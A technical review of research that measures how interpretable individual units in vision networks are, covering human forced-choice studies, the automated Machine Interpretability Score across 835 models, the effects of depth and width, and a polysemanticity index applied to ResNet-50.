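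The score also depends on how many images the participant sees. With a single strongly activating image instead of 18 reference images, accuracy in the second experiment was only 73% for real images and 64% for synthesised ones. An interpretability score therefore describes a unit together with a particular way of explaining it.

In principle, synthesised images should have an advantage over photographs because they can isolate a feature. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most would probably show birds, so a person couldn't tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or the sky behind the birds. But resolving this would do little to improve a person's score on the test, because the query image would probably show a bird too, and someone who thinks the unit detects beaks would still choose correctly.

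### Depth in GoogLeNet

The first experiment covered 45 channels, five from each of GoogLeNet's nine Inception modules, the blocks that make up most of the network. The researchers chose four of the five at random, one from each of the module's parallel branches, and picked the fifth because it looked easy to interpret.

Accuracy was high at most depths, and Borowski and colleagues saw no clear trend with depth. Only the first and last modules seemed slightly harder, with both real and synthesised reference images. Each channel had only ten responses per type of reference image, so one difficult channel could cause a dip like this. In the last module, only four of the ten participants were right about one channel with real reference images, although nine were right with synthesised ones. If the module's other four channels had scored the overall average of 92%, this channel alone would have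 lowered the module's score by about ten percentage points.

The forced-choice test showed no trend with depth, whereas the share of interpretable units mostly rose with depth in the dissection of AlexNet. Participants in the forced-choice test can match stripes to stripes without having a word for the pattern. If early units score lower in other tests partly because their features are hard to name, the gap between early and late layers should be smaller in this one.

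### Nine networks and 84 units from each

Zimmermann and colleagues moved the test from the laboratory to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The nine networks were GoogLeNet, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B, four versions of ResNet-50, and two vision transformers. One ResNet-50 was the ordinary version, and another had wider layers. A third, "Robust ResNet-50", was trained to withstand small image changes designed to mislead it. The fourth and one of the transformers were trained with CLIP's method on 400 million images paired with text.

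The group tested real reference images on all nine networks. They used synthesised ones only on the seven convolutional networks, because they found no convincing way to produce them for transformers. For each network and type of reference image, 63 participants completed 40 main trials each. This gives 30 responses for each of 84 units, with ten different sets of images per unit and three people answering each set. (The total of 767 units is slightly more than nine times 84, perhaps because some later tests used other units.)

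The experiments produced 133,310 responses from more than 1,900 people, and 76,000 responses passed all the quality checks. The group excluded responses from people who failed trials with obvious answers, finished implausibly fast or nearly always clicked on the same position. The group published both the accepted and the rejected responses as a dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The first version of the dataset was slightly smaller than these totals.

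The researchers drew a layer first and then a unit within it, so that the wide late layers would not dominate the sample. A channel in one of ResNet-50's 2,048-channel layers was therefore 1/32 as likely to be picked as one in a 64-channel layer. The resulting score describes the units of a typical layer and can differ from the average over all units in the network.

In most of the convolutional networks, units were sampled from convolutional layers, normalization layers and the outputs of whole blocks, but not from the first convolutional layer, because researchers can inspect its filters directly. GoogLeNet's units came only from the last layers of each Inception module, as in earlier studies, so comparisons between GoogLeNet and the other networks also involve different kinds of layers.

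### Larger, deeper and wider networks

With real reference images, all nine networks scored about 80%, and most differences between pairs of networks were not significant. ConvNeXt-B (89 million parameters) and the ordinary transformer scored lower than GoogLeNet (6.8 million). Zimmermann and colleagues had reasons to expect larger models to be easier to interpret. Extra units might reduce superposition, and models trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's.

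Real images helped people more than synthesised ones in every network where the group tested both. With synthesised images, Robust ResNet-50 scored significantly higher than every other network except GoogLeNet. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower with synthesised images, but there was no such relationship with real ones. So the type of explanation can change which network looks more interpretable.

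The group compared GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 to study the effects of depth and width. DenseNet-201 has about four times as many layers as ResNet-50, but it also connects them differently, and GoogLeNet differs from both because it has parallel branches. Only the comparison between ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50 isolates the effect of width, because those two models have the same number and arrangement of layers.

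Even here, only some of the layers are wider. In the standard version of the network, PyTorch's *wide_resnet50_2*, the inner layers of each block have twice as many channels as in ResNet-50, while the block's output has the same number. The last block is an example:

| Layer in the last block | Channels in ResNet-50 | Channels in Wide ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 512 | 1,024 |
| Second convolution | 512 | 1,024 |
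| Third convolution and block output | 2,048 | 2,048 |

This extra width made no clear difference. Both networks scored about 80% with real images, and Zimmermann and colleagues report that none of the design choices they compared significantly affected the interpretability of individual units.

The comparison could easily have missed a modest effect, though. Units could come from seven layers in each block: three convolutions, the three normalization layers that follow them, and the block's output. Only four of these are wider in Wide ResNet-50, so about 48 of its 84 units should come from widened layers. If widening a layer made only that layer's units more interpretable, the network's average would rise by about 57% as much as theirs.

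The group's planning figures give an idea of how large the benefit would need to be. In a pilot study, scores had a standard deviation of 0.15. With 84 units per network, the standard error of a difference between two networks is then

$$0.15\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{84}} \approx 0.023.$$

A difference had to be about 4.5 percentage points to be significant in a single test, which corresponds to a benefit of about 8 points in the widened layers. The real threshold was probably higher, because nine networks form 36 pairs and the group corrected for multiple comparisons. They designed the study to detect differences of 10 points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. The result is good evidence against a large benefit from doubling the inner layers, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

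### Early and late layers

To study depth, Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the scores of the tested units in each layer and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between these averages and the layers' relative depths. The correlation is 1 if each layer scores higher than the one before it, −1 if each layer scores lower, and around 0 if there is no consistent trend. All the scores come from trials with real reference images.

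| Network | Correlation between depth and score | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.28 | not significant |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.17 | not significant |
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 | not significant |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.09 | not significant |
| Wide ResNet-50 | −0.16 | not significant |
| ConvNeXt-B | −0.09 | not significant |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.39 | p < 0.01 |
| Transformer (ViT-B) | 0.26 | not significant |
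| CLIP transformer (ViT-B) | 0.64 | p < 0.001 |

The group concludes that a layer's position doesn't predict its interpretability well in most models, with the two CLIP models as exceptions. Seven of the nine coefficients are positive, but this is little evidence of even a weak general trend, because at least seven would have the same sign about 18% of the time if each sign were a coin flip.

The correlations for the CLIP models are much stronger than for the same architectures trained on ImageNet alone. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets might make later layers more interpretable and early layers less so. This would fit with the similar overall averages, since gains in late layers could cancel losses in early ones.

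However, the CLIP models differ from the others in their training task as well as the amount of data. They learned to match images with text, while the others learned to assign ImageNet labels. Descriptions cover many things that a class label leaves out, so they could encourage late units to respond to things people talk about. Training an ordinary classifier on an equally large labelled dataset, or a CLIP model on a much smaller collection of images and text, could separate the two explanations.

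The group also checked whether units that are inactive for most images are easier to interpret, which might help explain a depth effect if such units are more common in late layers. They measured how often a unit's whole activation map was zero or negative. In CLIP ResNet-50, this frequency had a correlation of 0.40 with the unit's score, the highest of the nine networks. The correlation was only 0.17, and not significant, in the CLIP transformer, where the depth effect was strongest, so inactivity is unlikely to be a common cause of the depth effect across networks. The group found no strong relationship across all nine networks.

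### Few units per layer

The correlations with depth are less precise than one might expect from the number of responses, because the 84 units are spread over many layers. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks with seven candidate layers each, or 112 layers. On average, 84 random draws would cover about 59 of them. The average for each of those layers would then be based on only 1.4 units on average, and often on just one.

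Differences between units within a layer can therefore drown out a real trend. Suppose the true layer averages rise steadily by an amount $R$ from the first layer to the last, the scores within a layer have a standard deviation of $s$, and there are $m$ tested units per layer. The expected correlation is roughly

$$r \approx \frac{R/\sqrt{12}}{\sqrt{R^2/12 + s^2/m}}.$$

A steady rise of 10 percentage points ($R = 0.1$) would give a correlation $r$ of only about 0.22, assuming the pilot's standard deviation of 0.15 and 1.4 units per layer. With 59 layers, a correlation needs to be about 0.26 to be significant. The study would therefore miss such a rise more often than not, although the group considered a 10-point difference between two models important.

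The same formula suggests that ResNet-50's coefficient of 0.16 corresponds to a rise of about 7 points, but the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. Wide ResNet-50's coefficient has the opposite sign, but two networks with the same underlying trend could differ this much by chance, so these results don't show that widening a network reverses the effect of depth.

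The coefficients are also hard to compare between architectures. The group tested only the feedforward layers of the transformers, and ViT-B has 12 blocks with two such layers in each. If the group sampled from all 24, each layer would have 3.5 tested units on average, and a rise of 10 points would give a correlation of about 0.34 instead of 0.22. This could explain some of the difference between the CLIP transformer and CLIP ResNet-50, but not the difference between each CLIP model and its ImageNet counterpart, because the group sampled both in the same way.

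More responses per unit would help a little. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimate in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* that even a perfect predictor of each unit's true score would correlate at only 0.82 with scores based on 30 responses, which implies that about a third of the variance between measured scores is noise. But testing more units per layer would help more, since most of the variance comes from real differences between units.

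Cost made it impractical to test many more units with human participants. The study cost about $12,000, and the group estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost another $25,000. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* describes an automated version of the test and its use on 835 models. On the paper's website, the researchers call the earlier comparison a "noisy average over a few units".

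### Less extreme images

The query images in the main experiment activated the units unusually strongly or weakly. For each unit, the group ranked ImageNet's about 1.3 million training images by how strongly they activated it. They took reference images from the top 180 and query images from the next 20, then did the same at the bottom of the ranking. The scores therefore measure how well people understand a unit's behaviour on roughly the 0.02% of images at each end.

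To see how far this understanding extends, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with less extreme query images. They kept the same reference images but chose strongly activating query images near the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. About 13,000 images activate a unit more strongly than an image at the 99th percentile does.

Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling as the query images became less extreme. With synthesised reference images, which the group tried only on ResNet-50, harder query images brought accuracy close to chance. The size of a unit's drop had little to do with its original score, so units that were easy in the original test didn't reliably stay easy. The group mistakenly used partly different units at different difficulty levels, but the 63 units common to all levels showed the same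 decline.

The harder test may be unfair if a unit responds to one feature at its maximum and another at moderate levels, because the reference images then don't show the participant what to look for. The group checked the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units and found that each had a single peak with smoothly thinning tails, which they take as a sign that the easier and harder images reflect the same kind of behaviour. This is weak evidence, because two features whose activations overlap can easily produce a single smooth peak, and the harder test used different networks. But if some units do respond to other features at moderate levels, the original test overstated how well people understood them.

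This matters for comparisons between layers, because the correlations with depth all come from the easy test. Suppose the images that activate a late unit most strongly all show dogs, while those that activate it moderately show dogs, rugs and bread. Suppose also that an early unit responds to diagonal stripes in proportion to their contrast. The late unit could then score higher than the early one on the easy test but lower on the harder one. If this were common, a trend towards more interpretable late layers could weaken or reverse as the query images became less extreme.

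The same limitation affects the comparison of widths. In a layer with too few units, a unit might respond most strongly to one feature and more weakly to several others. The images that activate it most could then already look coherent, and adding units to the layer would improve only its moderate responses. The easy test would not detect this improvement, and Zimmermann and colleagues didn't run the harder test on Wide ResNet-50.

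## Automated scoring of every unit in 835 vision models

Testing 84 units per network with paid participants left too few units in each layer to detect a modest effect of depth or width. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participants with a model of image similarity, which let them score more than 70 million units for interpretability in 835 models, almost all from timm, a public library of vision models. On average, units scored higher in later layers and in layers that were wide compared with the rest of their network. But the differences are small, and the analysis doesn't separate the effect of width from that of depth.

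### From image similarities to a score

The program does the same task as the participants in the human study. Let $E^+$ be the nine strongly activating reference images, $E^-$ the nine weakly activating ones, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two new images. The program distinguishes $q^+$ from $q^-$ by comparing how similar each is to the two sets.

To compare two images, the program uses DreamSim, which turns each image into a list of numbers with the help of several vision networks. The similarity $f$ is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so it lies between −1 and 1. DreamSim's developers tuned it to agree with people about which images look alike. The similarity between an image $q$ and a set $E$ is the average over the set:

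$$s(q,E) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{e \in E} f(q,e).$$

Next, the program calculates how much more each new image resembles the strongly activating set than the weakly activating one:

$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-,E^+) - s(q^-,E^-).$$

The right answer wins if $\Delta_+$ is larger than $\Delta_-$. Instead of counting right and wrong answers, the method turns the margin between them into a probability,

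$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where the constant $\alpha$ sets how confident the program is for a given margin. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of $p$ over 20 tasks with different images.

The group fitted only $\alpha$, using a random 5% of the units from the human study, so that the scores would cover about the same range as people's. They report a value of 0.16. The equation multiplies the margin by $\alpha$, but 0.16 can't be the multiplier. $\Delta_+$ and $\Delta_-$ each lie between −2 and 2, so the margin can't exceed 4 and no unit could score above $\sigma(0.64)$, or 0.65, yet the best units score 0.99. The results make sense if the program instead divides by 0.16, equivalent to multiplying by 6.25. A margin of 0.74 then gives a score of 0.99.

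Here is an example with invented similarities, for a unit that responds to stripes:

| New image | Similarity to the strongly activating set | Similarity to the weakly activating set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra ($q^+$) | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Beach ($q^-$) | 0.28 | 0.33 | −0.05 |

The margin is 0.40. Multiplying it by 0.16 gives a probability of 0.52, barely better than guessing. Dividing it by 0.16 gives 0.92. If two more tasks had margins of 0.10 and −0.04, dividing by 0.16 would give probabilities of 0.65 and 0.44, and the average over the three tasks would be 0.67.

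A unit's score therefore depends on how large the margins are as well as whether the answers are right. With a margin of 0.05 in every task, the program would choose correctly every time, but the unit would score only 0.58. This could happen to a unit that responds to a texture that people spot easily but that has little effect on the similarity DreamSim computes between whole images.

Scoring a model on one graphics processor takes less than an hour on average. The group estimates that the same work with human participants would cost more than a billion dollars. They left out each model's first and last layers, and units whose activation hardly changes across the whole of ImageNet. These nearly constant units are rare in most models but make up more than 5% of the units in 22. If widening a layer tends to create dead units, leaving them out makes wide layers look more interpretable than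 they are.

### Agreement with people

Across the units from the human study, the MIS has a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores, close to the limit of 0.82 set by noise in the human responses. The averages for whole models agree more closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 and a Pearson correlation of 0.98.

The agreement on whole models is less impressive than it looks, though, because a measure can rank models correctly while misjudging many of their units. When the group used two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS, the model averages still had correlations of at least 0.95 with people's, but the correlation for individual units was only about 0.5 with LPIPS and 0.7 with DISTS. The errors presumably cancel out in the average. Conclusions about depth and width depend on the averages for layers, and the group doesn't report checking whether those are right.

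The MIS was tested on units that no one had rated before. In GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, 236 people did the usual task on the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest. The high-scoring units had an average MIS of 0.99 in both networks, and the low-scoring ones had averages of 0.63 and 0.59. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. People's scores were close to the MIS predictions, with a correlation of 0.85 on the new data.

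This is strong evidence that the MIS can tell clearly interpretable units from clearly uninterpretable ones. But the two groups differ by 0.36 or more, while narrow and wide layers differ by only a few hundredths. A bias too small to matter in this experiment could easily matter when comparing narrow and wide layers.

### Scores by depth

To study depth, the group averaged the unit scores in each layer. They then sorted the layers of all models by relative depth and divided them into 30 bins with equal numbers of layers.

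The average scores start high, fall over the first fifth of the network, rise steadily after that, and drop in the last tenth. Most layer types show this pattern. The correlation between depth and score is 0.85 for convolutional and linear layers together, and 0.77 for batch normalization. Linear layers are fully connected, and most of those in the sample probably belong to transformers. For group normalization, which rescales several channels together, the correlation is about zero, but few models seem to use it.

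Interpretability rises with depth only through the long middle stretch of layers, a pattern that a single correlation can't show. The earliest layers score better than those a fifth of the way in. Earlier work has hints of the same pattern, since interpretability dips at AlexNet's second convolutional layer and GoogLeNet's last module is slightly harder to interpret.

Zimmermann and colleagues' human study found no significant depth trend in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, but this doesn't contradict the automated result. Without bins, the correlation between depth and MIS is 0.43 for convolutional and linear layers. The human study tested so few units per layer that this correlation would shrink to about 0.13 if the true layer averages had a standard deviation of 0.04 (an assumed value).

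### Scores by width

For width, the group compared each layer with the other layers of the same type in its network, and used five bins instead of 30. Width and interpretability had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 and a Spearman correlation of 0.70 in convolutional and linear layers. The correlations were weaker in batch normalization layers, at 0.41 and 0.50.

The differences in score are small. The bin averages lie between about 0.82 and 0.88 for width and between about 0.77 and 0.90 for depth. The human study would probably have missed an effect of width this small.

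In convolutional and linear layers, the 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile of the units' scores all increase with width, so the rise isn't explained by a few very good units in wide layers. But the 5th percentile stays between about 0.70 and 0.76, and the 95th between about 0.93 and 0.96. The gap between a layer's good and bad units is therefore around 0.2, several times larger than the difference between narrow and wide layers.

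### Correlations of averages

The high correlations describe bin averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between individual layers. If the correlation for individual layers is $r$ and each bin holds $m$ layers, the correlation for a straight-line trend becomes roughly

$$r_{\text{bin}} \approx \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/m}}.$$

Grouping the layers into bins of 1,000 raises a correlation of 0.26 to 0.99, and even one of 0.06 to almost 0.9. A high correlation between bins shows that a trend is regular, but the trend can still be weak.

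The group reports the correlations for individual layers in an appendix. In the table, the Spearman correlation comes first and the Pearson correlation second.

| Layers | Depth, bins | Depth, individual layers | Width, bins | Width, individual layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional and linear | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.38 | 0.70 / 0.94 | 0.24 / 0.26 |
| Batch normalization | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.35 / 0.33 | 0.50 / 0.41 | 0.10 / 0.06 |
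| Layer normalization | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.45 / 0.39 | not given | not given |
| Group normalization | 0.00 / −0.19 | −0.03 / −0.08 | not given | not given |

For convolutional and linear layers, a straight-line relationship with depth accounts for about 14% of the variance in interpretability between layers (0.38 squared), and a straight-line relationship with width accounts for about 7%. For batch normalization layers, width accounts for less than 1%.

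There are also only five bins, so a random order would produce a Spearman correlation of 0.70 or higher about 12% of the time. Chance probably isn't the main problem, because each average covers so many layers. But a value of 0.70 means that some bins are out of order, so the score doesn't rise with every step in width.

The published correlation of 0.94 for width combines convolutional and linear layers. In a February 2024 preprint, Zimmermann and colleagues reported the two layer types separately. The Pearson correlations between bins were 0.92 for depth and 0.97 for width in linear layers, and 0.82 and 0.83 in convolutional layers. The convolutional trends are therefore real but less regular than the combined figure suggests.

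The layers are also not independent observations, because the 835 models include more than a dozen ordinary ResNet-50s that differ only in their training. A quirk of that architecture would count many times.

### Why batch normalization behaves differently

Zimmermann and colleagues say it is unclear why width matters less for batch normalization. The definition of the MIS offers a clue. In a trained network, batch normalization multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another:

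$$y = \gamma x + \beta.$$

If $\gamma$ is positive, batch normalization doesn't change which images activate the channel most and least. If $\gamma$ is negative, the two sets swap places, and so do the two new images. The margin $\Delta_+ - \Delta_-$ stays the same in both cases, so a channel should have exactly the same MIS before and after batch normalization, unless $\gamma$ is so close to zero that the channel becomes constant.

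So the difference must come from layers other than the many convolutions that feed directly into batch normalization, such as linear layers and the convolutions of networks without batch normalization, or from some detail of how the software recorded the activations. Batch normalization layers also give a rough idea of what happens in the convolutions just before them, where the correlation between width and score for individual layers is probably close to the 0.06 to 0.10 in the table, which is almost no relationship.

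### Separating width from depth

Zimmermann and colleagues warn that depth could confound the width result, since later layers tend to be wider. The published correlations allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If $r_w$ is the correlation of the score with width, $r_d$ its correlation with depth, and $r_{wd}$ the correlation between width and depth, then the correlation with width among layers of equal depth is

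$$\frac{r_w - r_d\, r_{wd}}{\sqrt{(1-r_d^2)(1-r_{wd}^2)}}.$$

For convolutional and linear layers, $r_w$ is 0.26 and $r_d$ is 0.38. The group doesn't report $r_{wd}$, but one can calculate it for a single network from its list of layers. It is 0.59 for ResNet-50 and 0.93 for VGG-16, excluding the first layer and the shortcut connections.

| Correlation between width and depth | Remaining correlation between width and score |
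|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.59 (as in ResNet-50) | 0.05 |
| 0.93 (as in VGG-16) | −0.27 |

If most of the models resembled ResNet-50, depth would explain nearly all of the width effect. But many are transformers, which usually keep the same widths throughout, so the true value of $r_{wd}$ for the whole collection is probably lower. The calculation also assumes that the effect of depth is linear, which it isn't. Still, it shows that the published figures are compatible with almost no width effect.

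A layer's width is also tied to its role in its block. In a ResNet-50 block, the third convolution is four times as wide as the first two, and its output joins the shortcut around the block. In a transformer block, the wide linear layer comes just before the nonlinear step and the narrow one just after it. If wide layers score higher, the reason could be their role rather than their width.

One could separate these influences with a regression on the existing scores. For layer $l$ of model $m$, with relative depth $d$ and width $w$, the average score would be

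$$S_{ml} = a_m + g(d_{ml}) + c_{\text{role}} + b\,\log_2 w_{ml} + \text{error}.$$

The term $a_m$ absorbs differences between models, $g$ is a flexible curve that can follow the bends in the depth trend, and $c_{\text{role}}$ gives each position within a block its own level. The coefficient $b$ is the change in score when a layer's width doubles and all else stays the same. Treating each family of related models as one cluster when estimating uncertainty would keep the many ResNet-50s from making the result look too precise.

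An even simpler test would compare the same layer in models that differ only in width, which holds the layer's position and role constant. The collection already has four matched pairs for this, because it includes ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and wide versions of both, each trained with two different recipes. It also has eight versions of RepGhostNet, a small convolutional network, at widths from half to twice the standard one. For depth, the third stage of ResNet-152 has 36 blocks that all output 1,024 channels, so any trend across them can't come from width.

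### Would wider layers help?

The data give little support to the group's suggestion of widening layers instead of adding more of them.

The width analysis used relative width, which stays the same when every layer's width is doubled, so the correlation can't predict how doubling would affect interpretability. It could at most suggest widening some layers relative to others. The depth analysis has the same limitation, because relative depth describes a layer's position, not the number of layers in the network. Neither analysis tests whether adding layers is worse for interpretability than widening them.

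The one direct comparison is between Wide ResNet-50 and the ordinary ResNet-50. Among the nine networks from the human study, the wide version ranks just below the ordinary one in average MIS, but just above it when the test images are less extreme. The scores cover all the units this time, so a small sample can't explain the lack of a clear benefit from width.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, study when a trained classifier recovers the hidden variables that generated its data. They prove that with fewer units than the task needs, the best representation generally distorts those variables. With enough units, the best representation is a linear function of the variables, but a single unit can still mix several. They also prove that each unit represents exactly one variable when there are as many units as variables, activations can't be negative and training favours small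 activations. When there are more units than variables, the classification loss doesn't constrain the extra dimensions. So widening a layer that is too narrow might help, but widening it further won't necessarily make single units clearer. These proofs concern idealised models, and real networks may not meet their conditions.

The MIS can't show whether wide layers represent more things, either. It is an average over units, so a layer with 500 nearly identical dog detectors would score very well, and it would miss the extra concepts that Bau and colleagues found when they widened AlexNet. *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) proposes a way to measure this difference. It also uses a similarity model such as DreamSim in place of people, but to pick the odd one out among several images. The task measures how consistent a unit is when applied to the images that activate it most. It can also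 be applied across units to measure how different they are from each other, which gives a rough idea of how many concepts they cover. Running both versions on the matched narrow and wide networks would show whether added units bring new concepts or repeat old ones.

### Differences between models

The average MIS of a model ranges from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet has the highest. The best units score about 0.95 in almost every model, so most of the difference between models comes from their worst units. In some models, the scores form two separate groups, one only slightly above 0.5. The four models with the most variable scores are three ResMLPs and a GMixer, which are not convolutional networks. Much of the spread may therefore have little to do with convolutional layers.

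More accurate models tend to have lower scores, with correlations between −0.5 and −0.6. The human study found no such relationship when people saw real images, but it covered only nine networks. Among the models with the best combinations of accuracy and score, the score falls only slightly as accuracy rises. One version of ResNet-50 with group normalization reaches 81.2% accuracy on ImageNet with an average MIS of 0.901, while GoogLeNet reaches 69.2% with 0.908. More accurate models also tend to use newer architectures and training methods, so accuracy itself may not cause the lower scores.

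*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a later human study, compared six vision transformers and found no correlation between interpretability and performance on any benchmark. It collected 13,400 responses from 377 people, who predicted where in an image a feature would respond and described what it represented. With six models, however, a correlation has to be about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant, so the study could easily have missed one of −0.5. It also tested features extracted by a separate model rather than single units. The two results are compatible, and neither is much evidence of how accuracy affects the units of a convolutional layer.

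Like the main human scores, these averages come from the most extreme images. When the group recalculated the model averages with images near the 2nd and 98th percentiles, the scores fell and some models changed rank. They don't report depth or width curves for these images. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) suggests that the choice of images could matter. It scored features from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of features with only a few active at a time. The most interpretable features were easy to recognise even from examples that activated them weakly, but for the others accuracy fell sharply as activation decreased.

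### What changes during training

Zimmermann and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and scored all its units after each one. The untrained network already scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. The average score jumped to about 0.93 after the first epoch and then declined for the rest of training, while the network's accuracy rose.

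An average MIS of 0.93 is higher than that of any of the 835 finished models, so the quickest way to get a network with a very high MIS would be to stop training almost immediately. This illustrates a risk the group mentions, that people could build models that do well on the metric without being any easier to understand.

The later layers gained most in the first epoch, and the early layers didn't improve at all. A difference between early and late layers can therefore appear long before the network is accurate, while the width of every layer stays fixed. The preprint attributed most of the gain to the last batch normalization layer in each block, but the final version no longer singles out those layers. Their apparent gain may have been an artefact, because training code for ResNets often sets their scale $\gamma$ to zero at the start, which makes their output constant and their initial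 score uninformative.

The group's explanation for the decline is that a network first learns simple features that are weakly linked to the classes, such as blue for fish, and later replaces them with more complex ones. They show five units whose scores fell sharply, and the images that activate these units look less coherent after the last epoch than after the first. Three of the five are in the last convolutional layer. Perhaps the late layers gain the most from simple features and then lose some of that gain as they specialise, which would also help to explain why the scores of finished networks drop in the last tenth. Five chosen examples can't establish this, but plotting the depth curve after every epoch could test it.

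### Does the similarity model favour objects?

DreamSim relies on modern vision networks, some of them trained to match images with text. These networks are good at recognising objects, and so are the later layers of the models that the MIS evaluates. If a late unit responds to dogs, DreamSim rates its images as similar. If an early unit responds to diagonal edges, its images might show a staircase, a roof and a zebra, which DreamSim would rate as very different even though a person could notice the diagonals. The MIS might therefore rise with depth even if people understood early and late units equally well.

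The test's design could have a similar effect without any fault in DreamSim. A unit's 200 strongly activating images all come from ImageNet, which has roughly 1,300 training images per class. If a unit in a late layer responds most strongly to one breed of dog, all 200 images can show that breed. The task then becomes very easy for both people and the program, because any image of that breed is the right answer, whatever the unit detects in it.

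Some evidence suggests that the scores are not strongly biased toward objects. The earliest layers score well, and so do the simple colour and shape detectors after the first epoch of training. The scores also fall in the last tenth of the network, where a bias toward objects should raise them most. The group shows eight units for which the MIS and people disagreed. The four that the MIS scored too high come from the early or middle parts of their networks, while three of the four it scored too low come from later parts. If anything, these examples suggest a bias against late layers, but there are only eight, and the group chose them as illustrations.

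*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason for caution about measures based on image similarity. The paper studies features that sparse autoencoders extract from vision transformers. Its method captions small image patches and uses a language model to generate a hypothesis, based on the captions, about what a feature responds to. A language model then uses that hypothesis to predict the feature's activation on other patches. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, and a user study was used to check it. This score didn't correlate with any of the established metrics, including one based on the similarity of a feature's top images, and those metrics didn't correlate with each other. The paper didn't test the MIS, which closely matches human responses on the task it imitates, but the result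 makes it risky to assume that units with a high MIS would also score well on another test of interpretability.

The human data from 2023 would allow a direct check for a bias with depth. For each unit $u$ with a human score $H_u$, one could fit

$$H_u - \mathrm{MIS}_u = a + b\,d_u + \text{error},$$

where $d_u$ is the unit's relative depth. If $b$ is negative, the MIS overrates later layers compared with people, and the depth curve is too steep. With 767 units that have a relative depth and around 30 responses each, the estimate should be precise enough to reveal a bias as large as the depth trend itself. Recalculating the curve with DISTS, which uses an older network and pays more attention to texture, would be a useful second check.

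## Two late stages of a residual network, where the deeper one responded to more unrelated things

The human study and the MIS both measure how well someone could predict a channel's response. A channel can do well on these tests even if the images that activate it have several themes. In August 2025, Gupta and Kumar introduced the Polysemanticity Index, which is meant to detect several themes directly, and applied it to the last two stages of ResNet-50. The deeper stage scored as more polysemantic, although it has twice as many channels.

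### Scoring the themes in a channel's top images

Gupta and Kumar examined the third and fourth stages of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The third stage, layer3, outputs 1,024 channels, and the fourth, layer4, outputs 2,048. Their images came from Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of pictures 64 pixels wide, and they enlarged them to 224 pixels.

For each channel, Gupta and Kumar used a clustering algorithm to divide the 50 top patches, represented as points in CLIP's space, into two, then three, four and five clusters. They kept the division with the clearest separation and described the result with three scores.

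| Score | What it measures | How the study simulates chance |
|---|---|---|
| Separation ($S$) | how much closer patches are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one | rotating the points at random |
| Class alignment ($Q$) | how well the clusters match the images' class labels | shuffling the cluster assignments |
| Distinctness ($D$) | how far each cluster's best-matching text description beats the second best | using unrelated or shuffled descriptions |

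The raw scores need calibration because they can be well above zero by chance. Class alignment is a good example. It is the normalised mutual information between the class labels $y$ and the cluster assignments $l$,

$$Q = \frac{2\,I(y;l)}{H(y)+H(l)},$$

where $H$ measures how varied a set of labels is and $I$ how much one set reveals about the other. Suppose the 50 patches come from 50 different classes and the algorithm divides them into two clusters of 25. Then $Q$ is $2\ln 2/(\ln 50+\ln 2)$, or 0.30, however the patches are divided. The clusters have nothing to do with the classes, but the score looks respectable.

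To correct for this, Gupta and Kumar recalculate each score on 20 sets of randomised data. If these have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the calibrated version of a score $X$ is

$$\hat{X} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(X-\mu)/s}}.$$

In the example, every shuffle also gives 0.30, so the calibrated score is 0.5, or chance level. The index is the product $\hat{S}\hat{Q}\hat{D}$. It is about 0.125 for a channel at chance on all three scores and approaches 1 only if all three are far above chance.

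The calibration of the separation score can't work as described, because rotating a set of points doesn't change the distances between them. The separation would stay the same, and every channel should get a calibrated score near 0.5. But the reported layer4 scores distinguish real channels from randomised ones perfectly, so the software presumably randomised the points in some other way.

### Layer3 against layer4

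The median index in layer4 was higher than the 75th percentile in layer3, so at least half of the layer4 channels scored above three quarters of the layer3 channels. With this many channels, that difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Layer4 was more polysemantic despite being the wider stage, so a wider layer isn't necessarily less polysemantic. Extra channels should reduce sharing if nothing else changes, but a later stage may also represent more features. If layer4 had three times as many features and twice as many channels, for example, it would still have 50% more features per channel. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if someone widened layer4 itself.

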